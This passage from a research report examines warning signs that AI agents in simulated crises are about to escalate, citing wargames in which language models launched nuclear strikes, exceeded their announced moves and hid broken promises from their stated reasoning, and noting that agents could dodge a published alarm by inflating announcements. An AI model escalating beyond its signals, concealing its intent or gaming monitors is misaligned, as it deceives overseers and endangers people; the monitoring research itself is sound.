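| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 | 26% |

Claude's bias was close to zero, but only because many small overestimates balanced fewer large underestimates. The underestimates are the dangerous errors because they leave a player unprepared. As with ViEWS, it would help to compare the forecasts with a forecast of no change. Researchers could use Payne's published game records to calculate how far off the models would have been if they had always predicted that the opponent would repeat its last move.

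Some forecasts near deadlines missed by far more than the average errors, which Payne reports mainly for games without a deadline. On turn 15 of a game about mineral deposits, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns, and Claude predicted another major conventional operation (80). GPT-5.2 instead used a tactical nuclear weapon (450), an error of 370 points. In the 12-turn game that Claude was about to win, it expected a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850), an error of 600.

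In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it predicted only a nuclear threat. That was close to GPT-5.2's actual choice, a final nuclear warning, which an accident then escalated to all-out war.

A record of restraint shows how a player behaves when holding back has little downside. Suppose half of all opponents never use nuclear weapons, and the other half use them only if they are losing on the last turn. Both kinds behave identically for the first 19 turns of a 20-turn game. If the opponent is losing on turn 20, the chance of a nuclear strike is 50%, the same as it would have been without the record. A forecaster who only counts the 19 peaceful turns might estimate 1 in 21, or about 5%.

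To avoid this mistake, the forecaster should look at how similar opponents behaved on their last turn, or work out what this one would lose by waiting. A language model may not correct its forecast in time, even when it gets new evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which models typically changed their forecasts too little in response to new information.

### Seven candidate signs

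Several signs might show that an interaction between AI agents is about to cross a threshold. Payne, Chupilkin and the nuclear benchmark team found evidence on some of them, but none of these researchers used a sign to forecast what would happen in new games.

| Sign | How to measure it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Response strength above one | Size of each reply compared with the move that prompted it | Explains past price spirals, but untested as a forecast |
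| Growing signal-action gaps | Level of the move minus the level announced | Observed in games, but untested as a forecast |
| Disappearing concessions | Share of moves that offer something or pull back | Proposal |
| Approaching deadline | Turns left before an end date that both sides know | Effect found in experiments, but untested as a forecast |
| Faster exchanges | Time between moves compared with the agents' usual pace | Proposal |
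| Disagreement between runs | Answers when a model faces the same decision many times | Measured, but untested as a forecast |
| Rising variance | Spread of recent moves compared with earlier ones | Proposal for AI agents, based on mathematical models |

Response strength has the clearest theoretical basis, because Richardson's condition gives an exact limit, but it is hard to measure during a crisis. Suppose moves run from 0 to 100, provocations typically differ from their average by 30 points, and an agent's replies to the same provocation vary by about 20. If the estimated strength after ten exchanges is 0.9, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3. Narrowing that range to 0.8–1.0 would take about 180 exchanges, which are easy to run in a laboratory before deployment.

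The estimate also depends on how the researchers number the escalation ladder. If an agent answers a move at 125 with one at 250, its response strength is 2 on Payne's scale, but it would be close to 1 if the rungs were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the scale is arbitrary, it's safer to record how often an agent replies with a more severe move than the one it faced.

Signal-action gaps would have given little warning in two of Payne's most dramatic games. When GPT-5.2 surprised Gemini with a nuclear campaign, the gap over the last three turns was zero, then negative, then zero. In the other game, Claude announced 175 and chose 850 on turn 40, the last turn, so the gap appeared at the same time as the escalation. Watching for gaps at low levels, where Claude exceeded its announcements only 3% of the time, is more promising. Researchers could check whether those rare cases came before larger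 jumps.

An end to concessions can't be a useful warning sign in Payne's games because no model ever made a concession. An alarm based on their absence would have sounded in all 21 games, including the one that stayed below the nuclear threshold for 40 turns. To test this sign, researchers need a game in which concessions can benefit the players, so that they make some before they stop.

A deadline is the easiest sign to observe and can give the longest warning, since both sides may know the date from the start. How well it predicts escalation depends on which model is playing. At least one player reached the tactical nuclear level in each of Payne's 12 games with a deadline, but this also happened in 8 of the 9 games without one. GPT-5.2's own behavior differed much more between the two sets of games, though differences in the scenarios may account for part of that.

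There is less evidence on whether faster exchanges warn of escalation. Before the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts back and forth for about 15 seconds. But agents may also speed up because of a faster server or a harmless burst of work. Payne's games can't be used to test this sign because their turns aren't timed.

Disagreement between runs shows when a model might make a severe move, even if it usually chooses something else. The low agreement in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* suggests that such cases are common, although some of the disagreement may come from the random order of the options. Five runs are too few for a reliable alarm. If a model would choose a nuclear strike 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one strike is only 41% in five runs, but 96% in 30 runs.

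Disagreement between a model's answers gives no warning when the model is consistently aggressive. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of Touchent's English runs, so its answers showed no disagreement. Monitors should therefore record how severe the answers are as well as how much they vary. They also need access to the model, which is easy to get for one's own agent but usually impossible for an opponent's.

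The reasons a model writes for its moves aren't a dependable warning sign, because most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning when they broke a promise.

### Rising variance before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists look for growing fluctuations as a sign that a system is about to change abruptly. The same mathematics applies to two agents that respond to each other's last move. Suppose random events disturb each agent's moves in every round. If the response strength $r$ is below 1 and the disturbances have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of each agent's moves settles at

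$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-r^2}$$

| Response strength | Variance of moves (if σ² = 1) | Rounds until half of a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

As the pair approaches the tipping point at 1, small incidents cause larger and longer quarrels. A monitor could detect this without knowing either agent's intentions or rules.

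But to detect a doubling of the variance reliably, the monitor would have to compare about 66 independent moves from before the change with 66 from after it, and more if each move depends on the last. Payne's games, which lasted 16 turns on average, were too short for this. Network-defence agents might produce enough data in a minute.

The warning also appears only if the pair approaches the tipping point gradually. It does not appear if the two agents' response strength is above 1 from the start, or if an agent suddenly changes its behaviour on the last turn. Variance can rise because outside disturbances have grown, even if the agents are no closer to a spiral.

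### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose 5% of interactions cross a threshold, and a sign catches 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 interactions, 50 cross the threshold and the sign catches 40. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\%$$

The same sign can look excellent or useless depending on the base rate:

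| Interactions that cross the threshold | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 95% | 99% |

The last row uses the base rate from Payne's games, so a warning sign developed in such games should give a far larger share of false alarms in ordinary use.

An alarm that is right about 30% of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated risk of escalation from 5% to about 30%, while the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate to about 1%. If acting on an alarm always prevents the escalation, it's worth acting whenever the escalation would do more than 3.4 times as much harm as the action. A short pause for two software agents easily meets this standard, but a military mobilization might not.

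The 10% false-alarm rate must apply to whole interactions, not single checks. If a monitor checks every turn of a 16-turn game and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 81% of peaceful games will have at least one. To keep the rate at 10% per game, each check's false-alarm rate can be only about 0.7%.

Requiring two signs at once would help if their errors were independent. With two signs as good as the one above, 77% of the alarms raised when both appeared would be right, although they would catch only 64% of escalations. But signs calculated from the same moves will often be wrong together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

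### Is there time to act?

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) treats forecasting war six months ahead as a good compromise, because three months may be too short for a warning system to be useful and twelve is probably too far ahead to forecast reliably.

AI agents can leave much less time to react. At a response strength of 1.1 and ten rounds a second, hostility doubles in less than a second once it is well above zero. Nobody can read an alarm in that time, so the owners have to decide beforehand what it will trigger, such as a pause or a limit on what the agents may do. False alarms then matter more, because no person will filter them out.

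Earlier alarms aren't always better, because there is little to observe on the first day of a dispute. An alarm that early will usually rest on the base rate and on known facts such as a deadline. A staged system could respond to weak early signs with minor steps, like assigning someone to watch the dispute, and reserve major steps for stronger evidence.

### Warnings that provoke escalation

If a system warns that the other navy is about to attack, the government may send more ships. The other side sees the ships and has a new reason to attack, so even a false alarm can lead to a real attack.

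Of the 1,000 interactions in the earlier example, 50 would escalate without any warning. If a government mobilizes after every alarm, it might prevent half of the 40 escalations that the sign catches but provoke one in five of the 95 opponents that the sign wrongly flags. That would prevent 20 escalations and cause 19, leaving a total of 49. If the government phones the other side instead, it might prevent only 10 escalations but provoke just one, leaving a total of 41. These rates are invented, but they show that the response to a warning can matter more than its accuracy.

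The wording of a warning could also help. Saying "an attack is coming" encourages a pre-emptive strike, whereas saying "both sides are reacting more strongly than usual" gives a reason to slow down. Sending the warning to both sides at once, as an exchange does when it pauses trading, also gives neither side a head start. However, publishing a warning sign gives agents or their owners a reason to hide it. For example, if an alarm goes off whenever an agent's moves are more severe than it announced, the agent could avoid the alarm by announcing more severe moves.

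Successful warnings also make a system look less accurate than it is. If an alarm leads to a phone call and the crisis ends, the alarm looks false because the predicted escalation never happened.

### What would a sound test look like?

Researchers should write down which threshold they want to predict, how far ahead, how they will calculate the sign and what value will trigger an alarm. They should publish this before running the test games, as the ViEWS organisers did with their contest. Otherwise, someone who tries ten alarm levels for each of seven signs has 70 chances to find a combination that works by luck.

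The test games must differ from the ones in which researchers found the sign. More runs of the same game with the same models aren't enough, because a sign might work only for GPT-5.2 in a dispute over mineral deposits. Researchers should set aside entire scenarios and models for testing. Forecasts based on past restraint failed near deadlines, so researchers should also develop the sign in games without a deadline and test it in games with one.

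Tests on past human crises need an extra precaution, because a language model may have read how the crises ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve this. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ended and removed later information from the prompts, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out every leak. The safest test is to record forecasts about events that haven't happened yet.

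Researchers should compare every sign with three simple forecasts: always predicting the base rate, always predicting no change, and always raising an alarm. They should report how many escalations the sign detected, how many of its alarms were false, and how long before the escalation each correct alarm came. If the sign produces probabilities, they can use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). With a base rate of 5%, always predicting 5% scores 0.0475, so a useful sign has to score lower.

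The precision of the test depends more on the number of escalations than on the number of games. To measure an 80% detection rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 61 escalations. If 5% of games escalate, they would have to run about 1,230 games, nearly 60 times as many as Payne ran.

During this stage, nobody should act on the alarms, because an alarm that led someone to prevent an escalation would look like a false alarm. In a second stage, the researchers would randomly divide new games into two groups and pause games after an alarm in only one group. If 5% of games escalate without pauses and 3% escalate with them, about 1,500 games per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A third group with pauses at random moments would show whether pauses work better when they follow an alarm.

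Human leaders can't play as many games as software agents can, so for AI-advised crises, researchers could give human teams in wargames different warnings about the same situation and compare their next moves. Before a government relies on any of these warnings, this would at least identify the ones that make people more likely to attack.
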